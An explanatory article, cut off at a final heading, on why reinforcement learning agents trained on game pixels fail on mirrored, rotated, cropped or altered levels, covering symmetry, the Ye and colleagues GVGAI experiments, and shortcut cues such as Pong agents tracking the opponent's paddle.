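# Why game-playing reinforcement learning agents fail on rotated, mirrored and cropped levels

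## What should a player do when a level is rotated, mirrored or cropped?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Programs trained this way have beaten world champions at Go and learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. But Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, point to "a growing mass of evidence" that trained agents fail on even slight variations of the levels they practised on. A level is one layout of a game's walls, objects and enemies, including where the player's character starts. Some of these variations are purely geometric, such as turning the level by 90 degrees, mirroring it, shifting it or showing only part of it. The rules stay the same, but the right buttons to press may change,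 depending on what was turned.

### How an agent plays from pixels

At every step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the screen, and picks an action, such as pressing left. The game then returns a new picture and a number, the reward, which might be 1 for collecting a key and 0 otherwise. The state is everything the game program keeps track of to work out what happens next. In general the state is hidden from the agent, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, and the agent may need to build a substitute from its past observations and actions. With a fixed view, meaning a picture of the whole level that does not move or turn with the character, the observation and the state are nearly the same, so treating them as one does little harm until the picture is cropped.

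A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes it as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

π(s) is the policy's action in state s, R is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over all next states. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. So the value now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-values for best play only has to pick the action with the largest one.

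No table could hold a value for every possible picture, so a neural network estimates the values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) converts frames of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours to greyscale, then shrinks and crops them to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The network in the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes four such frames at once, which makes movement visible. Its first three layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the picture and record where patterns occur. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the next two have 64 smaller ones each. The third layer outputs 64 grids of 7 by 7, which the network joins into one list of 3,136 numbers. A layer of 512 units then combines all of these numbers, and the output layer returns one Q-value for each of the six possible actions.

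The third of those six numbers means "left" only because the game moves the character left when that number is the largest. In a mirrored level, the original estimate for "left" should become the estimate for "right", and the network's weights have to produce that swap.

### What counts as a symmetry

A level transformation changes a level's geometry and leaves the rules alone. Write g for such a transformation, gs for the transformed state and ga for the transformed action. Then g is a symmetry of the game if, for all states and actions,

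R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions for a symmetry. When the situation and the action are transformed together, the reward must stay the same and the consequences must be transformed in the same way. Transforming the situation alone is not enough. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart, a standard exercise in which pushing left in one state corresponds to pushing right in its mirror image.

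For the definition to cover levels, the state has to include the layout. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a state as a pair made up of the arrangement of the pieces on the board and the agent's position. A level and its mirror image are then two states of one larger game, and g maps one to the other.

Two terms describe how a function may respond to g. It is invariant if its output stays the same, f(gs) = f(s). It is equivariant if its output changes in step, f(gs) = g f(s). In a game with a symmetry, the best achievable values are invariant and a best policy can be chosen equivariant. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for robot arms and other problems with the same structure, and the argument is short. The best Q-values satisfy

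Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Now put gs and ga in place of s and a. Since g merely shuffles the states and the actions, every possible next state has the form gs′ and every next action the form ga′:

Q\*(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs′ | gs, ga) max Q\*(gs′, ga′)

The two symmetry conditions allow us to strike g from R and from P:

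Q\*(gs, ga) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(gs′, ga′)

So Q\*(gs, ga), as a function of s and a, satisfies the same equation as Q\*(s, a). When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, that equation has only one solution, so the two are equal. The value of a state is the largest of its Q-values, so gs has the same value as s. If a is a best action in s, then ga is a best action in gs.

An optimal policy can be chosen to be equivariant, but it doesn't have to be, because equivalent actions can be equally good. Suppose a character stands in the middle of an empty corridor with a key at each end. Mirroring the corridor leaves the state unchanged but swaps left and right, so an equivariant policy can't favor either direction. The construction that van der Pol and colleagues use splits the probability evenly over equivalent actions, so the character would go left half the time and right half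 the time. A player who always goes left breaks the symmetry but earns the same reward, so a departure from equivariance is a mistake only where it lowers reward.

The proof is also about best policies. It gives no assurance that training will arrive at one.

### A key, a wall and four moves

Consider as an example a level of nine squares, with a character C, a key K and a wall #. The moves are up, right, down and left. A move into the wall or off the edge leaves the character where it is. Reaching the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

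```
original     turned 90° clockwise     mirrored

. K .              C . .               . K .
. # .              . # K               . # .
C . .              . . .               . . C
```

In the original level, the quickest route to the key is up, up, right. The reward arrives on the third move, so the starting position has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left or down first wastes a step against the edge, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Moving right first has a value of only about 0.656, because the wall blocks the way up from the next square and the key is then four moves away.

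In the turned level the quickest route is right, right, down. In the mirrored level it is up, up, left. Both starting positions are still worth 0.81. The four Q-values are the same four numbers as before, attached to different moves:

| Move in the original | Its value | Same move after the clockwise turn | Same move after mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.81 | right | up |
| right | 0.656 | down | left |
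| down | 0.729 | left | down |
| left | 0.729 | up | right |

This exchange is action relabelling. For a policy that gives probabilities, it means reordering a list. Suppose the policy assigns 0.7, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.1 to up, right, down and left in the original level. After the clockwise turn, an equivariant policy gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.15, because each entry moves one place along and the last moves to the front. After mirroring, it gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05, with the entries for right and left swapped. Van der Pol and colleagues write this reordering as multiplication by a permutation matrix.

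Even in a level this small, a policy that doesn't relabel its actions can fail completely. If it still outputs "up" in the rotated level, the character pushes against the top edge and the picture doesn't change, so a deterministic policy keeps outputting "up" until time runs out.

Transformations can also be combined, and their order matters. Turning the level and then mirroring it makes the quickest route left, left, down, while mirroring it before turning it makes the route right, right, up. Four orientations, each with or without mirroring, make eight versions of any square level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) counts the same eight for a position in Go.

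Relabelling gets harder when actions have more parts. AlphaZero's chess network outputs a block of 8 by 8 by 73 numbers, one for each combination of start square and kind of move. Of the 73 kinds, 56 are moves of one to seven squares in a compass direction. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020) points out that simply reflecting this block gives the wrong move, because the start square crosses the board but a move to the north-east still points north-east. Other parts of an action should not change. In *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models* (2022), a quarter turn of the camera image rotates the horizontal components of a robot gripper's movement but does not change its height or opening width. A jump or fire button in a video game seen from above would also stay the same.

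### Turning the level, the picture or the view

Three different operations go by the name of "flipping" or "rotating" a game, and they call for different behaviour.

When the level itself is mirrored, the game program starts from the mirrored layout, but the left button still moves the character to the left of the screen. The player therefore has to relabel, as in the case worked through above.

Someone can instead flip only the picture while the game runs the original level. In the nine-square example, the player sees the same image as in the mirrored level, but the left button now moves the character right on the screen. The winning buttons are still up, up, right, as in the original level. The correct third move is therefore "right" here and "left" in the mirrored level, although the pixels are the same. No policy can choose correctly in both cases from a single still picture; it would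 have to press a button and see which way the character moves.

A tester can fix the mismatch by swapping the left and right buttons when flipping the picture, so that the player again faces a mirrored level. This is practical when nobody can edit the levels. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for Atari games, testing agents on horizontally flipped frames with relabelled actions that they had not seen in training. Anyone reading a result on "flipped" games therefore needs to check whether the buttons were swapped too.

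Such mismatches slow people down too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had 120 people play each version of a small platform game. The normal version took them 1.8 minutes on average. Another group played with all four arrow keys reversed and the picture unchanged, and took close to 3 minutes. So did a group for whom the whole game window was turned by 90 degrees and things fell sideways. Both groups also died more often. Their times were still short compared with the 20 minutes people needed when the experimenters disguised all the objects. However, each participant played only once, so the figures describe beginners playing an odd game. They don't measure how well a practised player carries a skill over to a turned level, which is what matters for a trained agent.

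The remaining operation turns the view with the character. Ye and colleagues rotate the picture, but not the level itself, at every step so that the character always faces up. If the character faces right in the level, "up" in the rotated picture means right in the level, so code has to turn each chosen action back before passing it to the game. Suppose the character starts out facing up in the original nine-square level, and therefore facing right in the turned level. The view undoes the turn, so the policy receives the original picture. It can output up, up, right, and the code passes on right, right, down. This agent-centred view handles the relabelling for rotations but not for mirroring, because no rotation moves a key from the character's left to its right.

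### Why cropping is different

Cropping a level hides part of it from the player, so many different levels can look the same. Unlike rotation and mirroring, cropping cannot be reversed. It does not pair each state with exactly one other state, so it cannot be a symmetry in the sense defined above, and no relabelling can make up for the missing information.

Suppose the player sees only the bottom-left four of the nine squares, which contain the character and the wall. The best first move is up if the key is in the middle of the top row and right if it is in the middle of the right-hand column, but the crop is identical in both cases. A policy that acts on the crop alone can do no better than choose the move that is most likely to be right. To do better, a player would have to remember what it observed earlier. An agent may therefore do worse on a cropped level because the crop removed information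 it needed to choose the best move.

"Cropping" has two different meanings in this literature. Ye and colleagues crop the view around the character, for instance to a window of five by five squares that keeps the character in the middle as it moves, in both training and testing. They accept the loss of distant information because actions in many games mostly have local effects. They note that this loss becomes a problem when the player must kill an enemy outside the window before it grows stronger.

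A random crop is a training device. It belongs to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the observations. *CURL* (2020), a method for learning from pixels, cuts a window of 84 by 84 pixels from a frame of 100 by 100 at a random place, uses the same place for all four frames in the stack, and goes back to the central window when it tests the agent. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) pads a picture of 84 by 84 with four extra pixels on every side and cuts it back to its old size, so that the picture shifts by at most four pixels in either direction. Neither window follows the character, and little is lost but some border. The effect is a small shift of the scene, and after a small shift the right button is usually still the right button. That is not so when the training picture gets rotated or flipped. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual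 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that visual tasks in this field are sensitive to angle. (The trimming of Atari frames to the playing area is neither kind of crop. It cuts away the same border every time.)

### Where the symmetry fails

Many games lack some of the eight symmetries of the square, and then the transformed action can be wrong. Gravity is the usual cause. In a platform game seen from the side, things fall towards the bottom of the screen. They still do when the level is mirrored from left to right, but a 90-degree turn makes a ledge that carried the character into a wall, so the condition on P fails. *Symmetry Detection in Trajectory Data for More Meaningful Reinforcement Learning Representations* (2022) found the same pattern in physical data, with symmetry in a vehicle's north and east axes but not in the axis that points towards the centre of the Earth. In the turned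 window of Dubey and colleagues, gravity turned along with everything else, so the symmetry held. It also holds if the state includes the direction of gravity and g turns that direction too.

Rules can also depend on direction. In the board game Breakthrough, pawns only move forwards, and *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) notes that a pattern probably loses its meaning when the board is rotated or flipped top to bottom, unless the players also swap colours. In chess, the rules for pawns and castling depend on direction too. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), the orientation of the board stops mattering once there are no pawns left and castling is no longer possible.

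On-screen text is a smaller problem, but it affects any test that alters the image rather than the level. Flipping a whole frame turns the score's digits backwards and puts them in the wrong corner, whereas mirroring the level inside the game leaves the score as it was. The game itself never produces the flipped frame, so an agent may fail because of the digits even if it could have handled the mirrored maze.

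Symmetry can also fail in some places and hold everywhere else. Chang and colleagues describe a task of reaching a goal in which the state lists only the positions of the agent and the goal. When both positions are rotated by 90 degrees, the rotated action still works from one starting point but runs into an obstacle from another, because the obstacle is not part of the state and does not rotate with it. The resulting error spreads to other states, because each state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it. They prove that values computed as if the symmetry held everywhere can be off by up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, or ten times that error when the discount factor γ is 0.9. They propose agents that give up the symmetry only where it breaks.

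## What happened when trained agents met mirrored and unfamiliar levels?

Ye and colleagues hypothesized that agents fail to learn a policy that works on other levels because they watch the whole level from a fixed view, and that the same learner would do better if the view followed its character. They based this partly on anecdotal evidence that agents playing Doom, a shooting game seen from the character's position, did not seem to have the same trouble.

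In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a single level of a small dungeon game called Zelda. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level. On four other levels by human designers they averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58, and on three of those four a player pressing random buttons did better. The walls and objects were in different places, so this result concerns unfamiliar layouts, not mirrored ones. Giving the agents a new computer-generated level in every game helped, but even with the best of these training schemes they scored less than half the possible points on the human-designed levels. More levels were evidently not a complete solution, so the image the agents receive was also worth examining.

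### Four games and their levels

All the games come from the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), a collection of small arcade games whose levels are grids of tiles. In Zelda, the player must get a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies or killing them with a sword. Simple Zelda has no enemies and no inner walls, only a key, a door and a character that starts in the middle of the room. In Boulderdash, the player must collect ten diamonds and then reach the exit while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. In Discrete Solarfox, the player steers a spaceship that never stops moving and must collect every diamond without touching the border or a bullet.

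For Zelda, the agents trained on five human-designed levels and were tested on 45 others. For Boulderdash and Solarfox, they also trained on five human-designed levels, but the 50 test levels came from the level generator of Justesen and colleagues, so both the layouts and their style were new. How much the style differed depends on the game. When Justesen and colleagues compared a thousand generated Boulderdash levels with the human-designed ones, every human-designed level was a distant outlier. In Solarfox, the generator starts the ship in the middle and repeats one pattern of gems across the map, and agents trained on such levels scored about as well on human-designed ones.

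Simple Zelda is the only game in which the test levels are mirror images. The key and the door were to the left of the character in all 1,190 training levels and to the right in all 1,190 test levels. Ye and colleagues describe these as all the possible levels of each kind, and the count matches a room size found in Griddly's *Zelda*, a port of the game to another framework. That room is 13 by 9 tiles with the outer wall, which leaves 11 by 7 tiles of floor. With the character in the middle, there are five columns of seven tiles on either side, or 35 tiles. The key can lie on any of the 35 and the door on any of the other 34, which gives 35 × 34 = 1,190 levels. If Simple Zelda uses a room of this size, its test set is exactly the mirror images of its training levels. The controls stayed the same, so a player had to swap left and right.

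Rotating every training level by 180 degrees would also produce this test set, because a half turn moves the left side of the room to the right, just as mirroring does. This overlap matters a good deal for interpreting the results.

### How the agents learned

The agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic). From each observation, its network produces a probability for every action (the "actor") and an estimate of the state's value (the "critic"). According to OpenAI, whose implementation the study used, A2C waits for several copies of the game to each finish a short, fixed-length segment of play before it updates the network.

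The segments in this study were five steps long. After each one, the algorithm compares what happened with what the network had expected:

advantage = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V(s′) − V(s)

The r's are the five rewards, s is the state at the start of the segment and s′ is the state at its end. If play went better than the critic predicted, the advantage is positive and the update makes the chosen action more likely in that situation, while worse play makes it less likely. An agent in Simple Zelda that walks left and finds the key therefore becomes more likely to walk left, which was enough to find the key in training because it was always on the left.

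The network was small, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and took four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Ye and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving, which took between 200 and 400 million frames. They trained three networks for every game and type of view to see how much the results varied between runs. Each network then played every training level and every test level 20 times. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the agent had never seen the test levels and could not learn from them. In Simple Zelda, each network played 23,800 games on the training levels and another 23,800 on the test levels.

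### Changing the view

Between the game and the network, Ye and colleagues inserted code that redrew the picture from the character's standpoint. With all the changes switched on, one move goes like this:

1. The code looks up which tile the character is on and which way it faces. The study took the position from the game engine, though simple object detection could find the character in the pixels too.
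2. It rotates the picture so that the character faces up.
3. It translates the picture, which means shifting it until the character is in the middle, and fills the empty margin with black.
4. It crops the picture to the five by five tiles around the character.
5. The network chooses an action from this picture.
6. The code turns the action back by the angle of the rotation and passes it to the game.

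The experimenters tested the changes separately and together. Cropping the picture around the character always centers the character, so cropping can't be done without translation, and only six of the eight combinations are possible.

### The drawing of the character gave the direction away

In preliminary runs, the Simple Zelda agents rarely won on the test levels, even with all three changes. In recordings of play, Ye and colleagues saw them go left, where the key and door had always been in training, rather than towards the objects. This was odd because the cropped view initially covers only ten of the 35 tiles where the key could lie, so the key started out of view in most levels. The rotation should also have removed any information about which way was left.

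The clue was the drawing of the character, which rotates with the picture, by a different angle for each direction the character can face. The network could use that angle to infer how the picture was turned relative to the room, and so which way was left. Ye and colleagues replaced the drawing with a plain coloured square, which looks the same after any quarter turn, and report that this improved test performance in every experiment.

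The character also started each game facing in a random direction, so the agent could not memorise a few opening presses that would take it to the left side every time.

The drawing is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Ye and colleagues compare it with a case in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the full training score, because the timer advances in step with progress through a level. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. The experiment did not involve mirrored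 or rotated levels, but in both cases a detail that no human player would steer by was enough to get through training.

The square may have a drawback, however. All the agents in the main experiment played with it, so those with the fixed view could no longer see which way their character was facing and had to infer it from the last four frames.

### What the agents won

The table gives the percentage of games won on the training levels and, after the arrow, on the test levels. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of the test result across the three networks.

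| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100.0 → 0.0 ± 0.0 | 76.7 → 0.4 ± 0.8 | 19.0 → 0.0 ± 0.0 | 87.7 → 49.0 ± 7.1 |
| Rotated | 100.0 → 70.5 ± 10.4 | 81.0 → 1.1 ± 1.3 | 12.3 → 0.1 ± 0.4 | 29.5 → 1.5 ± 1.5 |
| Translated | 100.0 → 3.8 ± 1.6 | 78.7 → 1.0 ± 1.5 | 30.0 → 0.2 ± 0.5 | 87.0 → 86.1 ± 3.0 |
| Translated and rotated | 100.0 → 49.0 ± 1.0 | 75.0 → 0.9 ± 1.4 | 28.3 → 0.0 ± 0.3 | 74.0 → 55.1 ± 12.2 |
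| Translated and cropped | 100.0 → 14.9 ± 3.1 | 66.7 → 5.2 ± 2.8 | 8.3 → 0.8 ± 1.3 | 95.7 → 90.7 ± 6.8 |
| Translated, rotated and cropped | 99.9 → 62.9 ± 3.6 | 65.7 → 22.0 ± 4.5 | 10.7 → 1.0 ± 1.3 | 85.5 → 86.4 ± 3.8 |

With the fixed view, the agents in Simple Zelda won every training game and almost none of the test games. Their test win rate rounded to 0.0%, which means they won fewer than one game in 2,000. The room was empty and the task was the same, so the test levels cannot have been harder in any ordinary sense. This is the clearest result in the study, and it comes from the game closest to a pure mirror test.

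But the agents can't have only moved left. In a room of the size worked out above, a character that does so wins only the ten of the 1,190 levels in which the key and the door both lie in its own row, with the key nearer. To win all 1,190, the agents must have done something else once they were in the left half. They may have steered towards the objects or roamed until they ran into them, and the share of games won doesn't show which.

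In ordinary Zelda, the fixed-view agents' win rate fell from 76.7% on the training levels to 0.4% on the test levels, or roughly eleven wins in 2,700 games. This drop is nearly as large, but it has more possible causes. The test levels had unfamiliar mazes, some of which may have been harder, and five levels are not much to learn a maze game from.

### Why rotation helped in a mirror test

Rotating the view with the character raised the result in Simple Zelda from zero to 70.5%. This is surprising at first, because rotation can't undo mirroring.

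The overlap noted earlier probably explains this. The test levels are the training levels mirrored, but as a set they are also the training levels turned by 180 degrees. In one test level, for example, the character might face up, with the key three tiles to the right and two up. Turning that level by 180 degrees gives a training level in which the character faces down and the key is three tiles to the left and two down. The rotated view turns the picture so that the character faces up again, which puts the key back at three tiles to the right and two up. Because the character started in a random direction, every test game has a counterpart of this kind among the training games. The rotated view therefore brought the test back to situations the agents had practised, without teaching them to handle a mirror image.

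By that argument, the agents with a rotated view should have won all of the test games, since they won all of the training games. They won 70.5% with rotation alone, 49.0% when the experimenters added translation, and 62.9% when they added both other changes. Something in the pictures must still have differed. The artwork may be the cause, because the drawings of the key, the door and the walls turn with the picture, as the character's drawing had. But when Ye and colleagues replaced every object with a plain square, they got about the same results as when they replaced only the character. They don't say what caused the remaining losses.

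Without rotation, the other changes helped little in Simple Zelda. Translation alone reached 3.8%, and translation with cropping reached 14.9%. Centring the view on the character doesn't help much when the key is on a different side of the character than it was in training.

### No change helped everywhere

In Solarfox, rotation alone cut wins on the test levels from 49.0% to 1.5%. It also cut wins on the training levels from 87.7% to 29.5%, so the agents' main problem was learning the skill in the first place rather than transferring it to new levels. Ye and colleagues suggest that rotation alone made it harder to extract where things were relative to the ship. That is plausible, because a ship away from the middle of the screen moves to a different part of the image each time it turns.

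In Solarfox, translation raised the test result to 86.1%, nearly the same as the 87.0% on the training levels. It helped because the player has to avoid borders and bullets and get close to gems, all of which depends on distances from the ship. With cropping added, the agents won 90.7% of the test games, the highest figure in the study. But this is little evidence that the same changes would work in mazes, because the fixed view had already reached 49.0% in Solarfox and the generated levels were not very different in kind from the training levels.

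In Zelda, rotation alone, translation alone and the two together all left the win rate on test levels at about 1%. Cropping with translation raised it to 5.2%, and combining all three raised it to 22.0%. Ye and colleagues think the cropped view helped because different mazes are more likely to share a small patch than a whole layout. The cropped views also lowered the win rate in training, which fell from 76.7% to 65.7% with the full combination. Even the best agents won about three times as often on the five levels they knew as on the 45 they didn't.

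Outside training, no result in Boulderdash passed 1%. This is little evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar levels, because they hardly learned to play the familiar ones. Their best average in training was 30.0%. According to the paper, the screen did not show how many diamonds the player had collected, so an agent without memory could not know when to head for the exit.

With only three networks per condition, some of the differences in the table are too close to call. In Simple Zelda, rotation alone beat the full combination by 70.5% to 62.9%, but the three networks behind the higher figure varied by about ten points. Ye and colleagues describe the standard deviations as low, which is fair for most of the Simple Zelda results but hard to accept for Boulderdash, where the fixed-view networks averaged 19.0% in training with a standard deviation of 29.1. The large differences, such as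 0.0% against 70.5%, hold despite this variation.

### How far the results reach

The rotation in the study's title is a remedy, applied to the agent's view in both training and testing. The study did not test a trained agent on a level rotated by 90 degrees. The only change to the levels that resembles a geometric transformation is the switch of sides in Simple Zelda, where the training was deliberately one-sided. An agent that had practised with keys on both sides might cope with a mirrored level much better. Simple Zelda does show that training on many levels doesn't protect an agent if they all share the same bias, since these agents trained on 1,190 levels.

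The other three games had only five training levels each, and the network was small even for its time. Ye and colleagues suggest that both factors, along with the lack of memory, may explain the poor results in Zelda and Boulderdash. They also mention that a larger network had generalised much better in other work. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes from the effect of the view.

Later results on the same framework suggest that levels need not be very unfamiliar to cause trouble. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a yearly competition in which agents learn a game on two levels and then play three hidden ones. Until 2019 the hidden levels looked quite different from the training levels, and no entry did well. For 2020 the organisers made the hidden levels by editing the layout of the training levels,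 without rotating or mirroring them. They changed one tile in the first hidden level and several in the second. For the third, they joined the top half of one training level to the bottom half of the other and moved the character's starting place.

Four of the five entries still ranked below an agent that pressed buttons at random. The winner, which the organisers had built, won 10 of 180 games, against 4 for the random agent. The ranking makes trained policies look somewhat worse than they were, because three of the entries played at random in games they had not trained for. Hu and colleagues partly blamed the use of whole screenshots as input, and they too switched to views centred on the character. This agrees with the hypothesis of Ye and colleagues, but the support isn't wholly independent, because Julian Togelius is an author of both papers and of the 2018 forerunner.

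Networks and training methods have changed since 2020, so the exact percentages apply only to the agents of that time. But in 2025, *Zero Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* still described getting agents that learn from images to work in new environments as "a difficult and open challenge".

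## Did the agents learn a strategy or memorise the picture?

A win rate doesn't show what a failed agent had learned. The fixed-view agents that failed on the mirrored levels of Simple Zelda might have memorised a route through the left half of the room, or they might have learned to look for keys and then looked on the wrong side. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests that change one thing at a time and record what the agent does next.

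### Four explanations and what they predict

An agent may have memorised a sequence of actions. Such an agent presses up, up, right because those presses earned a reward in training, and it hardly uses the picture.

An agent may respond to screen positions instead of learning a strategy, with a rule like "when the yellow shape is here, press right". It can still recover from a mistake as long as the mistake takes it somewhere it has been before.

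An agent may also follow a shortcut, such as a timer or another character whose movements happen to match the right action.

The agent may instead have learned a real strategy that works in only one orientation. It avoids enemies, jumps over gaps and finds its way round walls, but does so to follow a rule such as "keep going right".

The table gives what each explanation predicts. In the shifted level, the walls, the objects and the character all move by the same amount.

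| Explanation | Mirrored level | Shifted level | One object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sequence | Same presses as before, so it fails | Same presses, so it succeeds | Ignores the object |
| Responses tied to screen positions | Usually fails, often erratically | Fails once things leave the places it knows | No sensible response, though the new pixels may disturb it |
| Shortcut | Depends on whether the cue still points to the right action | Usually works if the cue keeps its meaning | Ignores the object unless it hides or resembles the cue |
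| Strategy for one orientation | Plays skilfully in the wrong direction | Works | Avoids an obstacle or collects a reward |

A mirrored level can reveal that an agent fails, but it does little to show why. In the mirrored version of the nine-square level described earlier, an agent with a memorised sequence presses up, up, right and ends up pushing against the edge. An agent whose strategy is "get past the wall, then go right" presses the same buttons. An obstacle on the route would distinguish them, because only the agent with a strategy would go round it. To find a shortcut, a tester has to vary the cue separately from whatever it stood for.

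### An extra pellet and an inverted formation

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a network whose memory they could partly inspect. Its convolutional layers turn the screen into a list of 256 numbers, which the network compares with 20 learned lists, called keys, for each action. Each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and the closer the match, the more that value counts towards the action's Q-value. Another part of the network learns to redraw the screen from the 256 numbers. It can also redraw a key, giving a rough picture of the scenes in which the network gives an action a high Q-value.

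For the maze game Ms Pacman, the redrawn keys showed yellow blobs in many different places. Annasamy and Sycara took these to be remembered positions of Ms Pacman herself. To test this, they added a pellet beside a path the agent had taken in training. The agent didn't eat the pellet and repeated its old actions. It was also very confident in those actions at first, which suggests that the 256 numbers did not encode the pellet.

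In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, and in training this cleared a roughly triangular group of alien ships. When the experimenters inverted the triangle, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the ships.

The pellet test is evidence against a general strategy of eating nearby pellets. It can't distinguish a memorised sequence from responses to positions, because both produce the same presses while Ms Pacman stays on her old path. The redrawn keys weakly favour responses to positions. When Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing the screen with the redrawn keys, the choices matched the agent's about 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choice among the nine actions. They say agreement of 80 to 90% would have suggested that the network was memorising arrangements of objects, and they think poor redrawing may explain why the figure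 was lower.

In Space Invaders, the agent may have been responding to positions, but a crude strategy of shooting from the left would explain the result just as well. Both tests used handmade examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent behaved this way. Still, after 10 million frames the agent averaged 6,132 points in Ms Pacman, while a more standard network with the same amount of training averaged 2,251. The agent could evidently score well without responding to pellets in general.

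### When a timer keeps the place

Song and colleagues call it observational overfitting when an agent comes to depend on parts of the picture that don't affect how the game works. Their main example is the Sonic scoreboard, whose timer advances as the agent progresses, so an agent can learn which button to press at each reading. The agent would then be following a memorised sequence and using the timer to keep its place.

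Like the scoreboard, clouds and background textures correlate with progress, because they slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards. The agents' choices were sensitive to them too. This may partly explain why covering the scoreboard raised the reward on unseen levels by only about a tenth, leaving it far below the 5,000 the agents reached in training. (The test runs began from different starting positions, so the training and test rewards are not strictly comparable.) The experiment shows that a shortcut was available and did some harm, but not that it caused most of the failure.

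Song and colleagues also measured how much a network can memorise. They drew the state of a simple control problem as a picture, using a different drawing method for each level, so that nothing learned on one level helped on another. A small convolutional network of a kind common in this field could master 30 such levels but not 50. A deeper network could master two but not five, and the third network, which had the most parameters, could not master even two. These results don't carry over directly to a maze game, but they make it believable that a small network could memorise the five training levels of ordinary Zelda.

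### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

Pong is the clearest case of a shortcut. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore return the ball by matching the height of the opponent's paddle.

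Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they could read how one of their agents chose its actions. The agent received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it chose actions with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. The tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They point out that the ball flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

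They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The ball and the agent's own paddle looked the same as before. Both the readable agents and the agents that had learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. In the normal game, the pixel agents had averaged 16.4 points, while random play averages −20.7.

In another version of Pong, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so the network can no longer infer the ball's height from the opponent's. Because both paddles are on screen, a failure here can't be explained by the network never having seen Pong with one paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance drops both when the opponent disappears and when its behaviour changes. They also built a large collection of altered Atari games, on which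 every type of agent they tested lost part of its score.

The other explanations fit this result much less well. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so no memorised sequence would have worked for long. The skill needed for the altered game was also within reach. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, the readable agents learned to play both the normal version and the one with the invisible opponent.

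Turning Pong upside down would not have exposed this shortcut, because the flip would have moved the ball and the opponent's paddle together. An agent that correctly swapped up and down could pass a mirror test and still be tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Running to where the coin used to be

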